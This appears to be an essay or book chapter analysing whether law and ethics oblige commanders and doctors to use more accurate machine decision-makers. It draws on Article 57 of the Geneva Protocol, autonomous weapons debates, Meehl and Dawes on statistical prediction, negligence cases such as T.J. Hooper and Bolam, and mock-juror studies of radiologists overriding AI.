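Even a weapon an army owns may be too scarce to use everywhere. Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, cites an estimate that a Predator or Reaper drone needs about 30 people to operate and another 80 to analyse what it sends back. Suppose an army has one guided missile left. Using it today instead of an unguided bomb would save 2 civilians, but keeping it for an attack in a crowded city tomorrow would save 12. A commander who keeps it is still trying to minimise civilian deaths. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, allows a similar exception when an army needs the safer weapon intact for a later mission.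 The exception needs limits, because a commander can nearly always think of a later mission that might need the weapon.

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed Soviet troops were pursuing his forces. They weren't, but a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his belief was reasonable. Wood points out that the rule holds people in different positions to different standards. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while the pilot of a fast jet often can't.

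Under this rule, a commander who has no reliable test results has an excuse for not knowing that the machine at the checkpoint is safer than soldiers. But once an army has measured how often the machine mistakes farm tools for rifles, its commanders can't treat the next death from that mistake as a surprise. Quéguiner adds that an army whose precautions have repeatedly failed must change them.

### Guided bombs and drones

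After the Gulf War, and after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, lawyers debated whether an army that owned precision-guided bombs had to use them. Most thought it did not. Danielle Infeld argued in 1992 that the law required armies to balance military necessity against suffering, but not to use the most discriminating weapon. Australia's 1994 military manual likewise left the choice to commanders, even where unguided bombs might cause collateral damage.

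Opponents worried that requiring armies to use guided bombs whenever they owned them would hold rich countries to stricter rules than poor ones, although the law of war is supposed to apply equally to both sides. Some also warned that the requirement would discourage states from developing such weapons, since an army without them could keep using cheaper, cruder ones.

Quéguiner rejects both arguments. The law exists partly to protect civilians, and an army with precise weapons can still spare them when its enemy lacks the same equipment. The word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on each side's resources. As for incentives, armies want precise weapons mainly because they are militarily useful, so they will keep developing them. Quéguiner concludes that an army must use precise weapons once it has them and their use is practically possible.

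The text of Article 57 supports Quéguiner, because another clause already forbids disproportionate attacks. On Infeld's reading, the clause about means and methods would therefore add almost nothing when an army chooses a weapon. But a duty to minimise civilian harm doesn't always require the most advanced weapon. In an empty desert, an unguided bomb may be adequate. Gross cites a finding that even in a city, a helicopter's unguided cannon can be more accurate than a Hellfire missile, because dust and glass interfere with the laser that guides the missile.

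Gross asks the same question about drones. No treaty requires armies to use them, and neither does customary law, which would need states to use them consistently and believe that the law requires it. Gross nevertheless derives a duty from existing principles. If drones hit military targets more accurately and kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, the duty to take feasible precautions favours using them. Given widespread opposition to drones, Gross doesn't expect states to write this into a treaty. The duty would develop case by case, as lawyers interpreted words such as "feasible" and "excessive".

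This depends on drones sparing civilians in practice, and even a precise weapon can hit the wrong house if the intelligence is wrong. Quéguiner describes American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 that relied on intercepted satellite phone signals. Tracing a phone doesn't establish who is holding it, and Quéguiner found attacks on such evidence hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets.

### A duty to use and a duty to buy

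The duty Quéguiner describes covers only weapons a state already has. States have no legal obligation to buy the most precise weapons on the market, even if they can afford them. Gross, however, suggests that a duty to use drones may extend to developing or acquiring them.

That raises questions that Gross leaves open. A country might decline to buy drones because it objects to them, wants to save money or doesn't expect to fight a war, and it isn't clear whether its reason should matter. If the duty applies only to states that own drones, it gives other states a reason not to buy them. If drones make war more humane, perhaps countries that have the technology should share it. Gross also asks what an army should do if the enemy jams its drones. Article 57 seems fairly clear that the army may then use the best of its remaining weapons, provided the attack is still proportionate, because a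 jammed drone isn't a feasible option.

The text offers little support for a duty to buy more accurate weapons. The rule on choosing weapons applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, and they choose from what their army has. The duty of constant care is broader, but it concerns military operations such as troop movements, not defence budgets. According to Quéguiner, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt has considered linking a duty to own precision weapons to a share of national income or defence spending. Schmitt doubts that states would accept such a limit on their freedom to set budgets.

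The result is awkward if two equally rich countries fight similar wars and only one buys the checkpoint machine. The law may require that country to use it, while the other country's soldiers can lawfully go on making 10 fatal mistakes per 1,000 decisions instead of 6, as long as they take the precautions open to them. Lawful conduct could still be wrong under either Riesen's moral duty to develop such weapons, which would apply to both countries, or Cantrell's claim-right, which is a moral claim that doesn't come from Article 57.

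### Whether the required weapon could be autonomous

The law can't require a commander to use an unlawful weapon, so if it already reserves the selection of targets for humans, it can't require an autonomous weapon, however few mistakes the weapon makes. Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, reviews what states have said on this point, finds no consensus, and concludes from this that the law doesn't currently require a human decision. He also argues that Article 57, on precautions, prescribes an analysis without requiring that a human perform it. Because machines may one day perform it as well as people or better, he thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, not the best "humanly possible".

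Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs an enemy position through cloud without seeing it. The pilot trusts the targeting team, which includes a lawyer and has already approved the target, and the aircraft's computer, which suggests when to release the bomb. Jensen infers that responsibility for precautions extends well beyond the person who fires the weapon. If the weapon were autonomous, the commanders who deploy it and the people who develop, review and approve it would be responsible.

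But in that example, humans have chosen the particular target before the pilot takes off, whereas with an autonomous weapon they may not have. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), emphasises that the user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Commanders therefore have to assess beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC thinks they can do this only under strict limits, and that they can't delegate the legal judgement to a machine.

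Jensen draws too much from the lack of consensus. States' failure to agree on a new rule doesn't settle what the existing rules mean. The ICRC's reading nevertheless doesn't rule out all autonomous weapons. A ship's captain who turns on an automatic gun in empty seas can make the required assessment in advance. An officer at a busy checkpoint would find it much harder, because many different vehicles might trigger the machine. The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose behaviour users can't adequately predict.

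Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, write that supporters of autonomous weapons hope these machines could harm fewer civilians than human-operated weapons. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, shares this hope. Having seen people commit many violations in real wars, Sassòli thinks it more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire.

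Sassòli attaches demanding conditions to this hope. The machine must perceive the relevant facts and apply the law to them, and its makers must ensure that it does nothing they didn't intend. It also needs constant updates on military advantage. A bridge may lose its military value once the enemy has crossed it, so civilian deaths that were proportionate in the morning could be excessive by the afternoon. Sassòli also wants agreed standards for comparing machines with humans, and a new account of which precautions are feasible. For example, a soldier may have to shoot from a distance to stay alive, whereas a robot could often move closer and check.

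Wood argues more directly that existing law can make the use of autonomous weapons "not just permitted, but obligatory". He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. The target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes an object such as a mop for a rifle. Both attacks are proportionate, but Wood concludes that dropping the bomb would be illegal unless the army needed the drone for another mission.

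One could object that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, while the drone shoots at them. Wood replies that the drone isn't an agent, so it can't attack anybody in the legal sense. The commander is the attacker, and directs either weapon at the command centre knowing that civilians will probably die. This reply works well here, partly because anyone the drone shot by mistake would have died in the bombing anyway. The checkpoint machine, by contrast, might kill drivers whom the soldiers would have let through.

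Wood's example also compares a robot with a bomb, not with a human decider. Suppose the army could fly the same drone by remote control, with an operator who looked before each shot. If the operator recognised the mops and reduced the civilian deaths to one without endangering the mission, Article 57 would rule out the autonomous mode as well as the bomb. If the enemy then jammed the radio link, the autonomous mode might again be the best feasible choice. Wood's reasoning therefore supports whichever feasible option is likely to harm the fewest civilians, which will sometimes include a human decision.

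A legal duty to use an autonomous weapon could follow from this, but only for particular attacks. The army would have to own the weapon and be able to spare it, and the commander would need good grounds to expect less civilian harm from it than from any other workable option. Without the standards of comparison that Sassòli asks for, a commander who keeps soldiers at the checkpoint can reasonably answer that nobody has shown the machine to be safer there. Bo (2025) goes further and rejects the "humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) comparison itself. This objection has some merit, because people still plan the attack and set its limits when a machine selects the targets.

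### What governments have said and written

If states agreed on a binding rule that a human must approve each target, Article 57 could no longer oblige a commander to let a machine choose, even if the machine made fewer mistakes. States haven't agreed on such a rule. The UN experts' report of September 2026 isn't a treaty, and the review conference in November gave no mandate to negotiate one. If states instead agreed to require the "context-appropriate" control in the experts' 2025 draft, users might comply by limiting a weapon's targets, area and running time, so Article 57 could still require an autonomous weapon in some attacks.

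The United States also has a written policy. A 2012 Department of Defense directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. Sassòli took the original version to rule out machines that make the final decision about targets. That reading seems too strict, because the directive doesn't require human approval of each target and includes a process for approving autonomous weapons. The department can also change the directive, since it is a policy and not an international commitment.

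Paul Ney, then the department's general counsel, explained the American position in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes. Ney said human control could help armies follow the law, but he saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". If he is right, a commander has no legal reason to insist on a human where a machine would protect civilians better. Ney argued only that states shouldn't invent new principles that stigmatise such machines, and didn't propose a duty to use them.

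More recent American remarks put more weight on human involvement. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account did include a commitment to keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase concerned AI in general.

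Bessent's remark is therefore weak evidence of a new legal rule, and "involved" could mean several things. An officer who switches on the checkpoint machine for an hour is involved in what it does, but doesn't decide whether to shoot at a particular car.

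## Whether doctors must use or follow the more accurate machine

Psychologists began arguing about this question decades before armies did, when the more accurate decider was often a formula that a clerk could work out on paper. Their research led to a blunt moral argument against relying on professional judgement. Courts had to decide the related question of whether a whole profession can be negligent when its members all work in the same way.

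### Meehl's comparisons and Dawes's conclusion

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgements (clinical prediction) with fixed rules for combining evidence (statistical prediction). Both were used to predict such things as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, which a rule might do by adding points for each previous conviction. The rules did at least as well as the professionals in every study. Later reviews of more than a hundred comparisons reached much the same result. Clinicians showed no advantage even when they had interviewed the person and the rule used no information from the interview.

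In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave evidence that even simple rules called "improper" linear models predict better than intuition. A linear model multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds up the results. It is improper if nobody has worked out the best weights, for instance if all the weights are equal.

In *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work*, Dawes (2005) draws a moral conclusion from this research in two ways. One starts from the principle that clinicians should give their clients the best predictions possible. If a tested rule makes fewer errors than clinicians do, a clinician who has no evidence of being able to improve on it should therefore use the rule without changing its answer.

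The other argument relies on the idea that people shouldn't attempt what they can't do. A psychologist who offers a personal judgement as an improvement on the rule is selling a service that, as far as anyone knows, psychologists can't provide. Dawes calls it "simply unethical" to assume, on self-confidence alone, that clinicians can do better. He is accusing such clinicians of dishonesty as well as carelessness, so his argument applies even to those who deny owing clients the best possible prediction.

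Both versions put the burden of proof on the professional. The general argument for using the more accurate decider depends on evidence that the machine is more accurate than humans on average. Dawes adds that once this evidence exists, an individual who claims to be an exception must also provide evidence.

In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, written when roughly 150 studies supported such rules, Dawes asks professionals to withdraw completely from the prediction if a well-validated and superior rule exists for the decision at hand. They need not withdraw from anything else. If a rule puts the chance that a lump is malignant at 30%, a doctor and a frail patient of 85 can still decide together whether to operate. The distinction between predicting and deciding matters less when a program reports "no tumour" and the patient goes home because of that result,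 since the prediction has then practically made the decision.

Dawes's strongest rejection of mixing rules with intuition is also specifically about psychology. In medicine, doctors and programs may make different mistakes, so a combination could be more accurate than either alone. If good evidence shows that it is, Dawes's reasoning supports using the combination.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore the formula. A medical equivalent would be a program that flags a shadow on a lung scan when the doctor knows the shadow is a surgical scar.

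But nearly every doctor who overrides a program believes that the case is special. Suppose a program answers yes or no and is right 90% of the time. Each override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding reduces errors only if the program is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, which is more than five times its usual error rate. In 1,000 cases, the program alone makes 100 errors. With 40 overrides, the total rises to 120 if doctors are right in 10 of them and falls to 80 if they are right in 30.

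Whether a doctor should overrule the machine also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as ordering a needless test, the doctor should overrule an all-clear whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds 1 in 21, and should dismiss a warning only with grounds for thinking the chance is lower than that. A mild suspicion can therefore justify an extra test, but an equally mild feeling that the scan looks fine can't justify sending the patient home. Under a duty to follow the machine, doctors should have much less freedom to dismiss its warnings than to order tests after an all-clear.

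Dawes would allow changes to a rule if they are systematic and pass the same kind of test as the rule itself. A hospital could record every override and the reason for it, then check a year later whether the overrides for surgical scars had been correct. If they had, the exception would become part of the rule. This is sensible for recurring exceptions, but it doesn't help the doctor who meets the first one. A workable duty to follow the rule needs to let doctors override it because of a decisive fact that someone else could check, such as an entry in the patient's surgical record.

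### When common practice is no defence

A doctor can act unethically by Dawes's standard without breaking the law. A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. Doctors have traditionally defended themselves by showing that they did what other doctors do. If that defence always worked, no doctor would have to use a more accurate machine until most others did.

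*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) traces the American challenge to this defence back to a case about tugboats. In 1928 the tug T.J. Hooper sailed along the Atlantic coast without a working radio and so received no storm warnings. Tugs did not yet customarily carry radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand found the lack of one negligent. Suitable sets were not expensive, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

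Hand later expressed the underlying idea as a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose a program costs $10 a scan and prevents one missed cancer in every 1,000 scans, and each missed cancer causes a loss of $300,000. The expected saving is $300 a scan, 30 times the cost, so by this formula a hospital that doesn't use the program is negligent.

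For a long time American courts were more lenient with doctors than with tugboat owners, accepting medical custom as a defence and often comparing a doctor only with others in similar places. Helling v. Carey (1974) was an early exception. Eye specialists had not given a patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma because their profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Washington's Supreme Court held that they should have given the test anyway, since it was cheap and the disease did serious damage. Many people criticised the decision and no other court followed it directly, but by 2009 almost half of the states judged doctors by what was reasonable instead of by what most doctors did.

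The legal standard can also change quickly once a technology proves itself. In 1910 a court in Washington heard that doctors used X-rays only as "a matter of extreme care", and it declined to treat the failure to take one as clear negligence. By 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a claim. But courts can also adopt a standard too quickly. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths during birth. Later studies undermined that hope, but Froomkin and colleagues report that the malpractice verdicts continued. A legal duty to use a machine could likewise remain in place after later studies undermine the evidence for it.

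English law gives professional opinion more weight. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) begins with Bolam (1957), in which doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint, and the patient was severely injured. Medical practice varied at the time, and the court ruled that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In Bolitho (1997), about a child who died after a doctor failed to intubate, the House of Lords explained that this opinion must have a logical basis, though the doctor still won. Two years later, in Marriott, a court used the requirement against a doctor who hadn't referred a patient for available diagnostic tests, even though the chance of serious harm was small.

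An English radiologist who reads scans without a machine's help is fairly safe from a negligence claim as long as responsible colleagues do the same and the radiologist can defend the practice logically. Habit would be a poor defence if good trials had shown that a cheap tool finds more tumours. A much better defence would be that the evidence is patchy or that the tool may not suit local patients.

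### A predicted duty and the fear of a closed loop

Froomkin and colleagues predict that once a machine is demonstrably better at a diagnostic task, existing American malpractice law will require doctors to use it. By "better" they mean that it misses fewer cases or raises fewer false alarms, without doing worse on the other. They have in mind a cancer doctor who consults a program instead of a radiologist, so the patient still sees a human being.

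They expect the usual obstacles to new technology to be small. New surgical devices often bring their own risks, require training and cost too much for a small hospital. But a program can run anywhere, so the hospital only has to send it the scan. In states that still accept custom as a defence, the pressure would build more slowly but become strong once most specialists used such programs.

At first the law might require a doctor and a machine to work together, because the doctor would catch machine errors that no human would make. If the machine improved until the doctor added nothing, using the machine alone would meet the legal standard of care. A doctor who wrongly overruled it would then be in serious legal trouble. Hospitals would save money by employing fewer doctors and giving each one more scans to review. The doctors' checks would become cursory, but they would probably remain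 as liable as before.

This is the reverse of insisting on a human decider, and Froomkin and colleagues don't welcome it. Programs learn largely from diagnoses made by doctors. If programs come to make nearly all the diagnoses, the new data will mostly record their own conclusions. If a program then mistakes a rare tumour for a harmless cyst, doctors will treat it as a cyst, the database will record it as one, and the next version of the program will learn the same mistake. If programs also choose the treatment, every patient with a given set of symptoms may get the same one, and nobody will find out whether another would work better.

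To prevent this closed loop, Froomkin and colleagues would define the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. They also consider a rule that doctors must consult the machine but are liable for overruling it only if they are grossly negligent. They worry this would encourage too many overrides. However, some patients may be unable to afford care under their preferred rule, because it requires paying for both a machine and a doctor.

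Their case for keeping the doctor rests on accuracy over time, not on a patient's right to a human decision, so someone who accepts the duty to use the more accurate decider can't dismiss it. If the machine alone would miss 6 cancers this year and the machine with a reviewing doctor would miss 7, keeping the doctor would mean one more death now but might prevent many more later.

But there may be better ways to break the loop than keeping a doctor in every diagnosis. A missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually, and a program could learn from this if hospitals linked old scans to patients' later records. Froomkin and colleagues say that such databases were uncommon when they wrote. For treatment, randomised trials could supply the missing variety. A small corps of specialists could also audit the programs, an idea that Froomkin and colleagues find attractive but hard to organise. Where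 these alternatives work, the closed loop gives doctors little reason to reject a machine's diagnosis.

### Berz's two stages

Berz argues that a tool's statistical superiority creates a duty under English law only if two kinds of transparency are in place first. One is required before a hospital adopts the tool, and the other each time a doctor uses it.

"Pre-deployment transparency" means doctors can find out what the tool is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. The tool must also have regulatory approval, and the patient must give informed consent. A doctor who knows the tool works less well for people like the patient may have to disclose this.

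Regulatory approval permits doctors to use a tool but doesn't oblige them to, because it mainly concerns safety and technical compliance. Berz thinks a duty also requires endorsement from an institution such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and devices are effective and worth their cost, because individual doctors can't be expected to check a complex program's statistics themselves. Given endorsement and enough information, a doctor should use the tool by default and must explain any decision not to. Acceptable reasons include that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient refused it, but unease alone isn't enough.

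"Post-deployment interpretability" requires that the doctor be able to understand, in medical terms, why the tool made a particular recommendation about a particular patient. A doctor learns little from a bare "malignancy risk: 0.72". Berz suggests adding the features behind the figure, such as the lesion's size and growth rate, along with the uncertainty and a warning if the patient differs from those in the training data. For images, a saliency map can highlight the parts that most influenced the result. Berz thinks a recommendation can't readily create a duty to follow it if the doctor can't question it in some way like this.

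Berz doesn't rule out a future duty. As doctors come to rely on a tool routinely, using it may become part of ordinary competence, and courts would then apply the usual Bolam and Bolitho tests.

### The average and the individual patient

Berz resists a general duty mainly because negligence law deals with particular people, while accuracy figures describe populations. A court faced this problem in XYZ v Schering (2002), where women claimed that a contraceptive pill had damaged their health. Studies could estimate how much the pill raised the risk, but couldn't identify which women it had harmed. If 50 women in a group would have fallen ill without the pill and 100 do so with it, the chance that the pill caused any one woman's illness is 50%. The court therefore considered whether the pill had to more than double the risk before a claimant could succeed. Judges have generally been reluctant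 to accept such figures in place of direct proof.

By analogy, Berz says that a claimant who blames a doctor for not deferring to a machine must show more than that the machine performs better on average. The claimant must show that the machine's advantage over that particular doctor made the difference for the particular patient, which Berz thinks claimants will rarely manage to do.

Claimants may find this easier than Berz expects. Nobody can find out what would have happened to a particular woman had she never taken the pill, but as Froomkin and colleagues explain, most machine-learning programs give the same result when run again on the same input. A claimant's expert could run the same version of the program on the original scan and see whether it flagged the tumour. That would be better evidence than anyone could offer about what a second radiologist would have noticed. It would largely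 settle whether a program that is more accurate on average would have done better on this scan, though it wouldn't show that the doctor had been unreasonable or that earlier treatment would have helped.

Berz also points out that a program that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. A radiologist who misses 3 cancers per 1,000 scans has no reason to defer to a program that misses 6. But she needs to know her own record. Without it, she is relying only on her confidence that she is better than average, which is what Dawes objected to. Hospitals could settle many such disputes by measuring their doctors' results.

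A third concern is that a tool may help most patients while harming a minority. Suppose doctors miss 10 skin cancers among 1,000 patients and a program misses 6, but among the 100 patients with dark skin, the doctors miss 1 and the program misses 3. Berz rejects sacrificing the few for the many, and this case doesn't require it. If doctors use the program for the other 900 patients and examine these 100 themselves, they miss 4 cancers in all, fewer than with either method alone. To do this, a hospital needs separate results for each group but not an explanation of each diagnosis, so the example supports Berz's first kind of transparency more than the second.

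### Following, overriding and keeping records

Doctors can't escape liability just by following the machine's recommendations. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an endorsed tool failed to flag a brain tumour. Relying on the tool would normally be reasonable, but it might be negligent if the doctor used the tool outside its intended scope or if the patient's history suggested a tumour. Where a life is at stake and the tool gives no discernible reason for its result, the doctor may also have to check that result by conventional means.

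When a doctor and the tool disagree, Berz suggests asking a second doctor, and automatically sending high-risk cases to human review if the tool's reported confidence is low. Doctors could also tell the patient about the disagreement, but most patients aren't equipped to judge whether the specialist or the program is right.

A hospital's records may decide a later court case. In Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan, the court refused to infer anything from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that a court may draw inferences against a hospital that should have recorded a tool's output and the doctor's response but didn't, though the patient would still have to prove the case.

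Such records would also show which kinds of override turn out to be right, as Dawes's approach requires. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That minimum is too short for judging overrides, since a missed cancer can take years to appear.

### An opaque tool that works

Berz's second condition could excuse avoidable deaths. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 10 treatable cancers a year, and the patients die. A new tool would miss only 6. Large trials on similar patients support that figure, and NICE recommends the tool, but it gives only a yes or no, and nobody can explain its individual answers. Doctors would be expected to run the tool but would have no clear duty to follow a warning they disagreed with. If they sent enough of those patients home, up to 4 people a year would die whom the tool could have saved, and courts might find no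 one at fault.

Berz could reply that a reasonable doctor would at least consider the warning, and that under Bolitho a refusal still needs a logical basis. These replies help the patients but weaken the condition that the warning be explained. If a doctor must act on an unexplained warning unless there is a good reason not to, the duty doesn't depend on an explanation.

The deeper argument for the condition is that doctors must be able to give reasons for what they do. A doctor can give one by saying, "This tool missed fewer cancers than radiologists did in large trials, and my patient is like the people in them." Doctors justify prescriptions in much the same way. Berz accepts that doctors rely on drug trials without knowing the fine details, but says the testing of AI isn't yet as dependable. Where that is true, it is a good reason not to impose a duty, though better trials would remove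 that reason.

In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that black-box tools can be used acceptably without explanations. Mishra considers three objections: that doctors can't tell when to rely on an unexplained result, that they can't share the decision properly with patients, and that nobody can hold them to account. Mishra argues that each objection either fails on inspection or raises a problem that can be solved without explanations.

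Mishra also stresses that restricting a program to steps people can understand may make it less accurate, because image-reading programs work well largely by tracking more variables, and more interactions between them, than a person can follow. Some researchers dispute that accuracy suffers. The alternative is to keep the complex program and add a simpler one that approximates its reasoning. Mishra describes the resulting explanations as, in a sense, "best guesses", and critics warn that they can mislead. Berz lists LIME, a method of this kind, among the tools that could satisfy the second condition. A doctor might therefore acquire a duty to follow a machine because of an explanation that misdescribes how it works.

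The best case for explanations is an example that Froomkin and colleagues mention. Researchers trained a program to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It was generally accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma patients in the data had a high survival rate because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Sending such patients home could have killed them. The problem didn't show in the program's overall accuracy score, but anyone who could see how the program used asthma would have spotted it.

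A supervised trial that let the program decide where patients went would probably have revealed the danger too. The example is therefore a stronger argument against trusting accuracy scores from old records than against trusting opaque tools in general. Explanations matter most when nobody has tested a tool in actual use.

A better version of Berz's rule would keep the first stage and require less at the second. The doctor would need to know only what information the tool had used and whether the patient resembled those in the trials. That is enough to recognise many broken-leg cases. For example, a doctor who knows that the tool used only the scan also knows that it took no account of last year's operation. A doctor who knew of no relevant fact that the tool had missed would have to act on the warning, usually by ordering another test. Mishra's argument doesn't establish this duty, because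 it concerns whether doctors may use an unexplained tool, not whether they must. The case for the duty also has to rest on the trial evidence and on what doctors owe their patients.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

No court appears to have held yet that a doctor must follow a more accurate machine. Berz wrote in March 2026 that doctors have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. None of the judgments Berz discusses concerns a doctor who rejected such a recommendation. Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how American cases might go.

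Legal scholars had expected doctors to face a greater risk of liability if they followed unusual advice from AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories, in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every story, the doctor's decision harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that the American experiments suggest the opposite of what the scholars expected, with jurors more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice than for accepting it. Tacconelli and colleagues ran their own randomised trial to see whether the same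 is true in countries where court-appointed experts decide such cases.

Researchers at Brown University randomly assigned members of the public to one of five versions of a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. One version involved no AI, and the others varied whether AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. In a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the bleed, but less so if they knew the AI's error rates, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported.

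A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. 75% of participants blamed the radiologist when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The bleed was missed either way, so participants were evidently judging the radiologist's care as well as the result.

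These participants read short summaries of invented cases, without expert witnesses or a judge's instructions, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. Like real jurors, they also saw only cases in which something had gone wrong, which is a source of bias.

An example from Berz shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1% of women who come for breast screening have cancer, and a test detects 90% of the cancers but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the test flags 9 of them, along with 89 healthy women. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right 89 times out of 98, but a jury would hear only about one of the 9 cancers she missed. Telling jurors the error rates helps to correct this, but it doesn't excuse the radiologist. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless test, further testing is justified when the chance of cancer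 is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A flagged woman's chance is about 9%, so the radiologist should have investigated further unless her own reading gave good grounds to think the chance was much lower.

Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice will take longer but should reduce liability. A hospital that bought AI to save time may not want to pay for the second reading, and its radiologists could protect themselves more easily by agreeing with every flag. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, expect software makers' concern about their own liability to make them include too much when a system searches records for anything relevant. If they do the same with scans, their caution and the radiologists' will both lead to more needless biopsies, and juries that hear only about missed cancers will not discourage this.

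## The argument that a human must decide even when the machine errs less

Some defenders of human control grant that a machine would kill fewer innocent people but still want a human to decide. They need a reason strong enough to justify the extra deaths, which in the checkpoint example come to 4 per 1,000 decisions.

### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law of war better than soldiers do. They still object to the weapons because the law permits a soldier to kill an enemy soldier who is asleep or in the bath, but never requires it. Armies can order their soldiers to shoot, yet somebody at every level, from the general to the rifleman, can still decide to let the enemy live. If a machine that attacks every lawful target replaces the rifleman, it will routinely kill people whom the law would have allowed him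 to spare.

Their main example, taken from Michael Walzer, is a story George Orwell told about the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature", and Orwell didn't feel like shooting him. No rule protected the man, so a machine that fired at any enemy soldier in the open could lawfully have killed him.

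Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice rather than compassion, because an opponent can answer an appeal to compassion by saying that soldiers also feel hatred. A human can decline to shoot for any reason, including a whim that nobody could have predicted. They connect this freedom with dignity, since people want to believe that they have some part in shaping their own lives. If programs settle every battlefield encounter in advance, both sides lose that belief, because the attacker can't have a change of heart and the target can't hope for one.

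The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus gave an earlier version of the argument in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016). Leveringhaus accepts that killer robots only carry out targeting decisions that their programmers have made, but objects that a robot can't do otherwise. A soldier can pity the person in the sights and decide not to shoot, while the robot fires because somebody decided weeks earlier that it should. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus describes the loss as a human's inability to revise a decision to kill, but doesn't think it makes the weapons morally repugnant, and considers their unpredictability a better reason for concern.

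The complaint that machines make every outcome a foregone conclusion is in tension with their unpredictability. A program can determine what a weapon will do without anyone, including its owners, knowing what that is. A soldier facing the weapon may therefore have good reason to hope that it will fail to detect him, but he can't hope that it will detect him and choose to let him go. That second hope has some value, but much of modern war already rules it out. For example, a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet can't see a soldier well enough to decide to spare him.

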